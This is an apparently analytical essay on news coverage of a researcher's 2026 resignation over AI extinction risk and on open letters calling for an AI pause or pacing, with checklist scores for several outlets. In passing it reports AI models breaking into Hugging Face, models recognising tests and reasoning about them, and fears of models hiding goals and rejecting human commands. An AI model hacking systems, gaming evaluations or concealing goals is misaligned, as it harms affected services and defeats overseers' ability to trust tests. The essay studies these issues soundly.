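In his first post, Coxon announced that he had resigned that day after three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". In the second post, he predicted AI systems that could hack anything, transform any field overnight and acquire real power and resources.

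In the third post, Coxon wrote that people who build AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but admit their fear in private. If he was right, readers who relied on what these people told reporters had been getting a milder version of their opinions. He weakened the point the next day by telling Time that anyone who called him a doomer need only look at the chief executives' public statements.

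He then turned to why such people keep building AI. He thought many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake. Those at Anthropic had, in his view, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. In his fifth post, he called this a hubristic gamble that a private company should not be launching from its Slack workspace. He had made the same complaint to the Journal, contrasting engineers' laptops in San Francisco with the desert site of the Manhattan Project.

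In the sixth post, Coxon said he was optimistic about coordination because warnings such as the Hugging Face attack had made it more realistic for American labs to agree on a pace. He added that preventing a global race might require steps that demand greater sacrifice, such as a "temporary ban on improving model capabilities". In the last post, he asked lab researchers whether they wanted to start a superintelligent "RL run" without a rigorous understanding of the system's mind. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by rewarding it for results.

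By 13 September, Coxon's first post had 169 million views and 790,000 likes, paddo reported. Jan Leike's resignation posts had drawn 6.1 million views in 2024 and Sharma's about 1 million, according to Lichtenberg. On the evening of the first day, PBS reported more than 70 million views, though the AP had already reported that the posts had reached more than 100 million people. X counts views, and one person can account for several.

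### The colleagues who answered

Evan Hubinger replied the same evening, about 80 minutes after Coxon's first post, according to the times encoded in their X post IDs. In his reply, he put the chance of extinction above 10 per cent and admitted that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence.

Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, posted about six hours after Coxon. Writing in a personal capacity, he said AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account broadly accurate. According to paddo, two members of OpenAI's safety staff, also writing in a personal capacity, posted that the labs should slow down. Anthropic's press office sent CBS a standard statement about the strength of the company's safeguards.

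paddo also lists Pachocki among the people who confirmed Coxon's account, quoting his remark that this was a time for extreme caution. But Pachocki wrote it in the blog post of 6 September, two days before Coxon resigned. It shows that a senior person at OpenAI was already worried, and it can't be a reply.

Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September, and the next day he made his remark to CNN about agreeing with Coxon. paddo compared the essay with the thread and found that the two men agreed about the danger but disagreed about the remedy. Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon did not want private companies to decide alone. paddo summarized Amodei's plan as Anthropic setting its own pace and inviting outside evaluators to watch.

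The replies help to explain the thread's reach. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom paddo quotes, called the spread a preference cascade, in which people reveal a belief they already held once they see others doing so. Lichtenberg suggested an availability cascade, a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein for a belief that seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. Both probably happened. What Hubinger, Marks and Benton wrote is evidence of what people at Anthropic think, but the view count adds nothing to that evidence, since a false warning could have spread in the same way.

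Lichtenberg thought the public was also more ready to listen. Opposition to data centres had grown quickly since February, and in one recent poll 64 per cent of respondents said building them rapidly was not a good thing.

### Why they race, and what alignment can do

Coxon and Marks largely agreed on why companies continue. Marks named commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. According to Nolan, Anthropic's staff also argue that a careful company has the best chance of working out how to build very powerful AI safely if it gets there first. Coxon told the Journal he had joined Anthropic because he found its safety work sincere. He left because he came to believe that no company could build such AI responsibly without government intervention or a slowdown across the industry.

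The argument for racing depends on rivals refusing to stop. By September that was harder to claim about OpenAI, whose chief scientist was publicly calling for a coordinated slowdown. Each company could still doubt that the other would keep an agreement, or that Chinese developers would join one. Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that there was perhaps "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about both OpenAI and China, and that it helped people justify pushing ahead.

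Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He worried that a company under pressure would have to cut corners or skip steps in overseeing its models in the future. That considerably qualifies his first post, in which he accused both companies of already acting irresponsibly. The two statements are consistent only if joining the race is itself irresponsible, which seems to be what he meant.

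Marks wrote that nobody can yet do alignment dependably and that existing methods can only "nudge AIs towards better behavior". Nudging is useful when an occasional failure is tolerable, such as a rude answer from a chatbot, but inadequate for a system that could do irreversible damage the first time it fails. Testing has also become less informative because models often recognise that they are in a test and reason about it, which Coxon described to Axios as a daily fact of the work. If a model behaves well because it has spotted the test, its developers learn little about how it will behave elsewhere.

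According to Nolan's reporting, company executives respond that there is no inherent conflict between capability and safety, because more powerful models also tend to follow users' intentions better. They accept that the consequences can be worse when such a model goes wrong. Whether this is reassuring depends on the size of the two effects. If a new model failed half as often but each failure did ten times the damage, the expected harm would be five times as large.

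Nobody has measured those effects for extinction, and Hubinger's 10 per cent figure is a personal judgement. Nolan compared it with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. The typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 per cent when asked about humans losing control of advanced AI.

Marks also wrote of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes". The blogger Sebastian Benthall found the phrase grimly funny and asked what could be similarly bad in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (2026). He defines risk as hazard multiplied by exposure and vulnerability. The exposure to extinction is enormous because it includes everyone who would otherwise have lived, but the hazard is just "AI", a term he considers too imprecise for the purpose. This is a fair complaint about Marks's sentence and the survey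 question, but it applies less well to Hubinger, who said plainly that he meant the death of all humans.

### Lossy self-improvement

Coxon told the Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. That forecast depends on recursive self-improvement. On PBS, Ramkumar explained the underlying fear that self-training models might become far more powerful, learn to reject human commands, and then decide they did not need people for their objectives.

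Lambert gave the most developed answer to it that week. He calls his alternative "lossy self-improvement", after the engineering term for a process that loses something along the way. Companies can use computing power to train a model or to search for a better recipe for training the next one. In his account, recursive self-improvement amounts to using more of it for the search, with AI doing much of the work.

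He argues that models are superhuman at mathematics and software engineering, but that their weaknesses elsewhere, and the need for people to decide which projects get staff and chips, will limit the gains. For example, if AI instantly did 80 per cent of the work of developing a model and people did the other 20 per cent at their usual speed, development would go five times faster, and it could go no faster until AI took over some of the people's share.

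Someone who shares Coxon's view could accept the arithmetic and reply that a fivefold speedup is already frightening, and that the share of research done by humans keeps shrinking. The disagreement is therefore about whether there will long be some part of research that AI can't do. Lambert wrote, correctly, that there is no proof that self-improvement leads to the risks these researchers forecast, but there is also no proof that humans will keep a share of the work.

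Lambert's argument also does not apply to the summer's break-outs, which involved models that people had trained, and he takes the risk of cyberattacks seriously. If he is right, companies and governments have more time to deal with such problems than Coxon thinks.

### How the story was launched

According to paddo, the Journal published an exclusive interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts that specialise in AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. The timing led paddo to conclude that the story was under embargo, meaning that a source briefs a reporter early and the newspaper holds the story until an agreed time. Companies also use embargoes for product launches.

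Coxon soon gave interviews to Axios, Time and Wired, and later appeared on Fox News. He did not respond when the Associated Press contacted him.

Lambert called it "opportunistic media coordination" and denied that it was a mass political campaign. He suspected that Coxon had told safety advocates of his plan in group chats and asked them to spread the word, a practice Lambert considers normal. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who had refused to sign its exit agreement, happened to appear on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert could see why this looked like a well-executed campaign, but thought nobody involved had known how widely the thread would spread.

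Émile Torres, a philosopher who criticises the movement concerned with extinction risk, was more suspicious. Torres (2026) wrote in *AI Safety, Explained* that the publicity appeared to be a coordinated effort by people who share a set of futurist ideologies. Lambert and Torres both think that people who already believed in the danger helped to spread the thread, and they differ mainly about what to call this.

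This affected who explained Coxon's claims, though it has no bearing on whether they are true. On Wednesday evening PBS invited Ramkumar, the reporter with the exclusive, as its only guest on the subject. He was well informed, and he was also assessing the importance of a story his own newspaper had broken. The anchor, Geoff Bennett, told viewers that Ramkumar had spoken exclusively with Coxon, so they could take that into account.

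Coxon answered accusations of a stunt by saying that he had nothing to gain. Anthropic's staff receive their first shares after six months, and he told Axios that he had left after four. Axios also reported that he still held shares in OpenAI, which was preparing its own public offering. On PBS, Ramkumar said Coxon no longer had "skin in the game", and Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* repeated the part of the Axios interview about Anthropic without mentioning OpenAI. A man who accuses his former employer of gambling with lives is unlikely to be trying to raise its share price, but Coxon gave up only his stake in Anthropic.

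### The first week's reports

The substance checklist gives these results for five reports from the first days.

| Report | Claim | Evidence | Reply | Decision | Interests | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Journal, in To Vima | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 4 of 5 |
| The AP, in MPR News | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 4 of 5 |
| Fortune, by Nolan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 of 5 |
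| PBS News Hour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 of 5 |
| Gizmodo | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | 2 of 5 |

Coverage of Coxon's resignation rates higher than most of the 2023 coverage of Altman's firing, partly because the facts were easier to obtain. Coxon had written down his views, and the break-outs gave reporters something concrete to discuss alongside them.

The Journal explained the fear of self-improving systems clearly and linked it to the recent hacks and to a bill to pause model development. But everyone it quoted agreed that the danger was serious. It quoted no independent researcher who disagreed, and Anthropic had not yet commented when the story ran.

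The AP's mark for the reply is generous, because neither company had responded and the reporters used an earlier promise by Anthropic to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". They also left out Hubinger and Marks, who had both replied to Coxon well before the story appeared on Wednesday afternoon. The story therefore reported only Coxon's opinion, and readers could not learn from it that the person in charge of alignment science at Anthropic shared it.

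Nolan did include them, along with the companies' reasons for racing, the executives' defence and the planned share offerings. PBS covered all five items in seven minutes, and Ramkumar made clear that the worst case was a possibility to which researchers assign probabilities. Bennett, however, spoke as if the 10 per cent figure were Coxon's. The thread contains no number, and the figure came from Hubinger, who had said more than 10 per cent.

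In these two reports, the reply came from people with a business or political interest in the answer. PBS had David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the president on AI and accuses companies like Anthropic of spreading gloom to promote their models and shape regulation. His argument is about their motives. PBS, the AP, the Journal and Gizmodo all left out Lambert's argument that self-improvement will be slower than lab staff expect. Their audiences could learn who was frightened and why without learning that AI researchers dispute the forecast.

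Stanciuc, in The Next Web, gave the most careful statement of Coxon's position. Stanciuc noted that Coxon's argument was more specific than the usual summary, and that he had called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. Stanciuc also explained why Hubinger could accept the same facts and stay.

Gizmodo wrote mainly about Coxon's sudden fame. It called him a "Doomlord", suggested reading his words by a campfire with a torch under the chin, and speculated about his career. Much of this is strategy framing with jokes, though it also mentioned the Journal's exclusive and correctly said his news was not new.

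The reports also differ on dates. Nolan dated the posts to Monday, but The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), the AP and the Journal all correctly date them to Tuesday. A copy of the first post in Osterhout's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (2026) is stamped 00:04 on 9 September in universal time, when it was still Tuesday afternoon in San Francisco. Time zones may also be why Stanciuc placed Hubinger's reply on the following day.

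Reports also disagree about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic. He told Axios four months, which fits his statement that he left two months before his shares were due. paddo repeats that figure but also cites a Daily Caller report that he joined in July, which would make it about two months. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who runs a risk consultancy, expressed surprise that anyone could be so certain "after six weeks on the job". Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* reported only that he moved earlier in the year. The worst version was the headline on a longer AP story that Fortune published, Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), which described him as alarmed by what he saw in three years "at the lab". He had spent those years at two labs, mostly at OpenAI.

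This matters because length of service makes a witness more believable. Four months is a short time to judge Anthropic, and Coxon trained models rather than working on alignment. But Hubinger and Marks do work on alignment, and they confirmed the part of his thread that would have been hardest for a newcomer to know.

### The critics

The angriest criticism of the press came from the technology journalist Karl Bode, who wrote in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026) that reporters had spent weeks telling the public that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everybody. But none of the Journal, AP, PBS and Gizmodo reports describes AI as conscious or sentient. The Journal wrote that AI systems can adopt "nefarious goals" and try to hide them, and Ramkumar imagined future models deciding they did not need people. Both described AI as having intentions,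 but a program can pursue a goal without being aware of anything. Bode also calls sentience Coxon's primary concern, but Coxon's thread doesn't claim that AI is sentient.

Bode also thought reporters had been credulous, a criticism that is better supported. The Journal, for example, did not quote a doubter. On PBS, Ramkumar said it was undeniable that the risks were rising, and Bennett replied that the risks were "undeniable for sure", a different and larger claim.

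It is harder to establish who gains from the alarm. Bode argued that talk of doomsday helps companies exaggerate what their software can do and obtain laws that protect them from competitors, while distracting the public from corruption and pollution. In France, Thibault Prévost made a similar charge in *L'IA va tous nous tuer* (2026), published on the media criticism site Arrêt sur images, where he called the coverage a journalistic failure and a media panic that delighted the industry.

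The timing gives them some support. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion, and had presented itself to investors as the responsible developer. But the temporary ban on improving models that Coxon had suggested would have been very bad for those investors. The Journal, the AP and Nolan all mentioned the planned offerings, so their readers had enough information to be suspicious. Comparing articles can't show whether talk of extinction draws people's attention away from present harms, which would have to be tested with experiments.

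Other critics found Coxon too vague. Forlini (2026) complained in the Fortune commentary *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that he offered no screenshots, emails or examples of leaders ignoring a warning. She quoted the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who said Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company because he had revealed nothing private about their practices.

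Coxon's interview with Axios confirms Krietzberg's point. The word "whistleblower" in the Axios headline is an odd fit for him, because a whistleblower normally exposes conduct that an organisation has hidden, and Coxon was objecting to a policy that Anthropic's chief executive defends in public.

Forlini wrongly wrote that Coxon suggested no new legislation and did not say what people should do. In his sixth post, he had proposed agreements between American labs on pace and possibly a temporary ban, and he had told the Journal that governments needed to intervene, though these proposals lacked detail. Forlini quoted the seventh post at length but did not mention the sixth.

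Hugh Linehan, a columnist at the Irish Times, made the same complaint about journalists in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, writing that the coverage had left readers "uncomfortably short on answers" (Linehan, 2026). It did leave the two most important questions unanswered, which are how fast self-improvement would go and whether alignment methods will hold up on stronger models. Researchers can't answer either question yet, but reporters could have explained what evidence would help settle them. They could also have put Lambert's objections to Coxon during one of his many interviews.

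People disagreed just as sharply about whether the alarm deserved so much coverage. Nathan Hamiel, who writes about the risks of new technology, considered the extinction claim absurd and wrote in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (2026) that Coxon had been breathing the fumes of the industry. The Information's *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw* described shock waves through the AI industry and far beyond, but its headline called him a "doomsayer", which is usually an insult.

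Others thought the attention was overdue. Doyle (2026), in *Will AI kill us all?*, wrote that the biggest surprise was how few people had already heard of the danger. *Concerns over AI Corporations’ Safety Failures Reach Fever Pitch*, from the consumer group Public Citizen, treated the resignation as the latest of several warnings from inside the companies. Lichtenberg counted at least four earlier warnings since 2023, from people more senior than Coxon.

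The press had reported all of those but had not given the subject much space. Allaham and colleagues found few mentions of existential risk in AI articles from 2022 to 2024. Doyle would presumably call that far too little, while Hamiel might well think it more than enough. Which of them is right depends on how serious the danger is.

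## Open letters: what signatories asked for and what was reported

Six weeks before Jacob Coxon resigned, more than a thousand people who build AI signed a joint request to the US government. Coxon could explain his own reasons at any length, but people who sign an open letter have to share one text, and the more people sign, the less of each person's views it can include. Campaigners and lab staff have published at least five prominent letters about advanced AI since 2023, with requests ranging from a worldwide pause to a change in employment contracts.

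### A pause, a sentence and a prohibition

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the campaign group Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a "public and verifiable" pause. If the labs did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose the pause. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules for independent auditors to enforce.

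The pause the letter called for was narrower than it sounded. The Future of Life Institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to stop all AI research or withdraw products already on the market, and that the pause would affect very few developers. It added that its explanations, including those of the letter's main demand, did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views. The letter also did not specify how to measure whether a new system was more powerful than GPT-4, or how to verify that a lab had stopped.

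The Decoder reported the letter's demand before naming signatories, and noted that three DeepMind researchers had signed. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* identified the letter as one Elon Musk had signed. When a Fox reporter asked the White House press secretary about the letter, she did not say whether the administration would urge Congress to regulate AI.

Journalists soon found false entries on the list of signatories, including the name of China's president, Xi Jinping. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said he had not signed and disagreed with the premise. Reporters were right to check the names because the organisers were relying on them, but a forged signature doesn't affect whether a pause would work.

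Not all the genuine signatories wanted the pause either. Emad Mostaque, then head of the AI company Stability AI, signed and then wrote on Twitter that he didn't think a six-month pause was the best idea. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later asked early signatories for their reasons and found that relatively few were worried that AI would soon threaten humanity, although the letter had asked whether people should risk losing control of civilisation.

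In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed it. The New York Times led its report with industry leaders' warning that their technology might threaten humanity's existence, which was a fair summary.

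The signatories proposed no mechanism, so reporters had none to explain. Reporters could still have asked the three chief executives what they would do differently if they meant what they had signed. All three kept building, based on the reasoning about rivals that Coxon later attacked. The sentence was short enough for people on both sides of that argument to sign.

The Future of Life Institute tried again in October 2025 with a statement whose signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The Associated Press led with Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, who had signed alongside computer scientists and the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. The breadth of the alliance was newsworthy, and the organisers had plainly sought it.

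But the conditions matter a good deal, and they got less attention than the names. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed, said the proposal was not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense, only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Other signatories may well have wanted an ordinary ban. The statement left open who would decide that scientists agreed, and how a government would tell that a company was building superintelligence before it succeeded.

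### The right to warn

Lab employees wrote their own letter in June 2024, a few weeks after the public learned of OpenAI's exit contracts. Of the thirteen signatories, eleven were current or former OpenAI staff and two were current or former DeepMind staff, according to the Guardian report that Kip Currier quotes in *OpenAI and Google DeepMind workers warn of AI industry risks*. TechRepublic noted that everyone who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

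In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they listed risks from entrenched inequality to human extinction, but their demands were about contracts and procedures. Stars and Stripes (2024) set out the four principles they wanted companies to accept:

- Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks.
- Staff and former staff would have an anonymous way to raise concerns.
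- Companies would support a culture of open criticism.
- Companies would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

The promise about confidential information was the boldest, and it depends on the distinction between confidential information and trade secrets. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, explained the distinction in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. Trade secrets are what a competitor could use to copy a system. Confidential information is everything the company hasn't published, including internal discussions and safety systems that give it no commercial advantage. An employee could therefore reveal that a company had ignored a failed test without revealing how the model worked. Saunders thought the principles should let people get a concern addressed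 without having to trust the company to handle it alone.

The Guardian stayed close to the letter in its opening, which covered the lack of safety oversight and the call to protect whistleblowers. VentureBeat ran a headline about OpenAI researchers who "slam" the company and want a right to warn "to avert human extinction". The signatories had listed extinction last among the risks and addressed their principles to every frontier lab, not just OpenAI. VentureBeat did reprint the whole letter below.

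In Senate testimony that September, Saunders (2024) said he had resigned because he lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about artificial general intelligence on its own. He also asked for an independent oversight organisation and mandatory transparency, neither of which was among the four principles. Neel Nanda, who worked at DeepMind and had previously worked at Anthropic, said when he signed that he had nothing he wanted to warn about at either company, but thought the protection would matter later. It was therefore inaccurate to describe all thirteen signatories as insiders alarmed by their employers.

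### The request of July 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The signatories wrote that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. They argued that progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control the systems, and that society may need more time. They also argued that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody has the means to slow everyone together. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

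No company had to slow down under this request. It was also about only one part of the field, recursive self-improvement.

According to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, the letter began with 1,134 names and had 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories included Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, Google's AI safety lead Anca Dragan, and Ilya Sutskever. Jan Leike signed as an employee of Anthropic. Reporters had reduced his resignation from OpenAI to a remark about shiny products.

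*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reprinted Andrew Trask's estimate that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's had signed on the first day. These figures are rough because Trask took workforce sizes from LinkedIn and counted signatures by searching the letter's web page for company names. Nobody prominent from Musk's AI business had signed.

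### What the tools might be

The signatories named no tools. Mowshowitz reported the policy researcher Tim Fist's observation that the letter specified no interventions and offered no evidence that would convince lawmakers. Mowshowitz thought it would have been a mistake to try. But the companies had given some indications in June.

Philstar (2026) reported that Anthropic had compared the problem to nuclear arms control and warned that it would be harder, because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the industry has a gas pedal "but it doesn't have a brake pedal". Gizmodo reported in *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* that OpenAI followed days later with a memo by Altman and Pachocki, which proposed an international organisation able to slow frontier development when necessary.

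If the leading companies agreed to limit how much computing power they spent on letting AI systems improve their successors, the main difficulty would be checking compliance. Each company would need to know that the others were keeping to the limit, but none would willingly show a rival its code. Mowshowitz cites research on whether a model's internal calculations can be reproduced exactly. If they can, an inspector could rerun a small sample of what a company claims its chips were doing and compare the results. A mismatch would suggest that the chips had been doing something else. An agreement would also need a way to find undeclared data centres and some penalty for cheating.

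Jason Wolfe, a signatory from OpenAI, thought the government should start domestically by requiring companies to be more open about training, what they do with models internally and how fast they are progressing. Fist also recommended starting with transparency and monitoring, along with stricter enforcement of chip export controls.

Existing American oversight mostly covered model releases. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting new models, suspending two of Anthropic's for several weeks and delaying one of OpenAI's. But one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A government that checks models only before release would not have examined it, which is the best reason for the letter's emphasis on development.

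### How companies and the government answered

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. OpenAI said the world might at some point need to pace AI and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic pointed to its own research on self-improvement. Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately reply to CNN.

The right-to-warn signatories had made demands of their employers, but these staff were asking the government for something that two of the largest labs had requested a month earlier. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman told reporters in Washington that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had already discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials.

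The companies disagreed more in their other letters. Four days earlier, Microsoft and many other businesses had published a defence of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Willison noted that OpenAI later signed it and Anthropic did not. A government that can slow a few companies can't easily slow everyone who has downloaded a powerful model, so OpenAI's two endorsements are in some tension. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described Altman as trying to keep the benefits of openness while building an emergency brake, and placed the letter among rival plans from the heads of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Anthropic and Meta. The article reads like an account of a contest between moguls, but it explained what each of them feared and proposed.

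The administration gave no clear answer. Axios reported on 2 August that the administration was close to issuing a voluntary process for reviewing the most advanced systems. Three days later, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that officials were working with companies on undisclosed safety measures, while lawmakers called the administration's strategy "ad-hoc". Both approaches could help with pacing, but neither is an international effort.

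By September officials were mostly responding to the chief executives. Huo (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, reported that Amodei and Altman had joined those urging caution. David Sacks, who advises the president on AI, told them to go ahead and slow down but to expect nothing in return. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reported that he wanted companies to answer for harm through product liability rather than seek official approval. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) quoted Sacks as saying the worry was "becoming a panic". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026) reported that Donald Trump insisted he was not downplaying the risk.

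Sacks was repeating a version of an objection critics had raised in July. The AI Daily Brief listed charges of virtue signalling, naivety about China and regulatory capture, in which companies obtain rules that suit them. Critics also asked why the industry needed Washington to stop work it could stop itself. The signatories cited competition. If each lab does better by racing whatever the others do, all of them will race, even if all would prefer to slow down together. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and a government can end it by binding every lab at once.

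That answer is good but incomplete. OpenAI had paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack, so a lab can stop for a while without being ruined. Companies could also negotiate with one another, though Geoff Penington, a signatory from OpenAI, pointed out that antitrust law makes that difficult. On regulatory capture, experts told the AP in September that Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules (PBS News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). Even if the companies have that motive, they could still be right that nobody can enforce a slowdown.

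### What reporters made of it

The headlines differed on what the signatories wanted. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) was accurate. Washenko's *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* (2026) was too broad, since research on verification is not regulation. Euronews' *The people building AI now want governments to slow down* (2026) turned a request for the ability to slow down into a request to slow down.

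CNN made the same mistake in a story that ABC7 ran as *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). CNN wrote in the first sentence that top staff were urging the government to slow AI development so that safety could catch up, then correctly described a call for tools in the second. Readers might not have noticed that these were different requests.

Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, wrote "The names are the story" and listed them. She then explained that the letter was "not a call to stop" and that it asked the government only to make pacing possible later. This order is reasonable for a news report if readers reach the explanation.

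Nolan gave the fullest account. She opened with the number of signatories but wrote in the same sentence that the tools were for use "if it ever becomes necessary". She explained self-improvement and misalignment, and why a government would have to verify that everyone was slowing down. She called the language "slightly vague", which most reporters did not mention. Her article scores four out of five on the substance checklist, and CNN's scores three. Neither article examined what the companies might gain from rules they would help to design, and CNN's also included no reply.

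Axios explained the prisoner's dilemma well and gave the economic case against a slowdown. But it wrote that signatories "explicitly acknowledge" that no lab can risk slowing down alone, when they had acknowledged only "intense competitive pressure" against it. Axios's stronger wording makes racing look unavoidable, the claim Coxon disputed when he resigned.

### One text, many opinions

Signatories could add personal comments on the letter's website, and 76 had done so by 29 July. Others explained on X why they had signed. The signatories disagreed about nearly everything the letter did not address.

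| Signatory | Employer | View |
|---|---|---|
| Leo Gao | OpenAI | Surviving the race requires a coordinated slowdown. |
| Micah Carroll | OpenAI | Countries may soon urgently want a joint slowdown, or an indefinite ban on AI development. |
| Dean Ball | OpenAI | A slowdown may never be necessary, but having no plan for one would be negligent. The US and China could start without other countries. |
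| viemccoy (a username) | OpenAI | Stopping would be wrong, and so would a permanent pause. |
| John Schulman | Thinking Machines | Labs should start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved. |

Four of these five people work for the same company, yet their opinions differ. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, told Fortune that the signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause". That may be true of them, but it isn't true of Gao and Carroll. The headlines about a slowdown fit Gao's view but misrepresent viemccoy's.

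The most senior signatories interpreted the text differently too. Pachocki and Amodei both signed it in July, when it used the word "pace", but by September Pachocki wanted a coordinated slowdown and Amodei insisted that pacing need not halt progress. Amodei had also called for tighter controls on the chips China needs, the day before he signed a request for international cooperation. He could argue that the controls give America something to bargain with, but a Chinese official might see them as a reason not to cooperate.

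Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book predicting that superhuman AI would kill everyone, went through the letter clause by clause. He thought the public could take "emerging risks" to mean today's hacking incidents, while signatories had in mind machines replacing humanity. He wanted the letter to mention an option to stop before automated research ran out of control. Mowshowitz agreed with Soares's wording but defended the published version. He wrote that the ambiguity was deliberate and that the word "stop" would have lost the organisers many signatures.

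Organisers gain signatories by removing whatever people disagree about, and this trade-off explains much of the thin reporting. By the time a reporter sees the letter, the argument is gone, leaving the number of signatories, which takes a minute to check, and a list of job titles that editors recognise. A reporter who wants the argument has to look for it, although in July 2026 it was further down the same web page as the letter. CNN quoted Schulman's comment and Axios quoted Gao's, but neither contrasted two signatories who disagreed.

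### What a count can show

A defender of the coverage could say that a letter's purpose is to show how many people agree, so the number of signatures is its main evidence. Schulman gave almost exactly this reason for signing, writing that the letter helps to establish "common knowledge", meaning that everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. A researcher at OpenAI who would accept a slowdown may assume that people at Google would not. A long list of names from both companies corrects that assumption, and news reports spread the correction far beyond the letter's readers. One of Mowshowitz's readers, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, added that public signals like this make it safer for politicians to act. Another doubted that the letter would influence Washington, since letters from staff work best on their own managers, as the one demanding Altman's return did in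 2023.

The defence is largely right about the one-sentence statement of 2023, which did nothing more than record agreement. It applies to the July letter only if the news report also describes correctly what people agreed to. A reader who was told that 1,100 employees wanted AI slowed down immediately got the correct number but a false account of the request.

Nolan, Axios and CNN also all gave the total number of signatories without saying how many people could have signed. About 4 per cent of the staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed on the first day. The other 96 per cent did not necessarily disagree, since many of them work in sales or law, and some may not have seen the letter or may have worried about their jobs. But the small share who signed makes "the people building AI" too sweeping a description of the signatories. The concentration of senior scientists among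 them is probably more informative than the total.

A signature is better evidence of conviction when signing carries a risk. In 2024, current OpenAI staff withheld their names from a letter about the right to criticise their employer. Two years later, about 350 signed a request that their employer had helped to write and endorsed the day it appeared. They may have believed in it just as strongly, but they risked much less by signing.

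## Access, licensing deals and grants: the ties between newsrooms and their subjects

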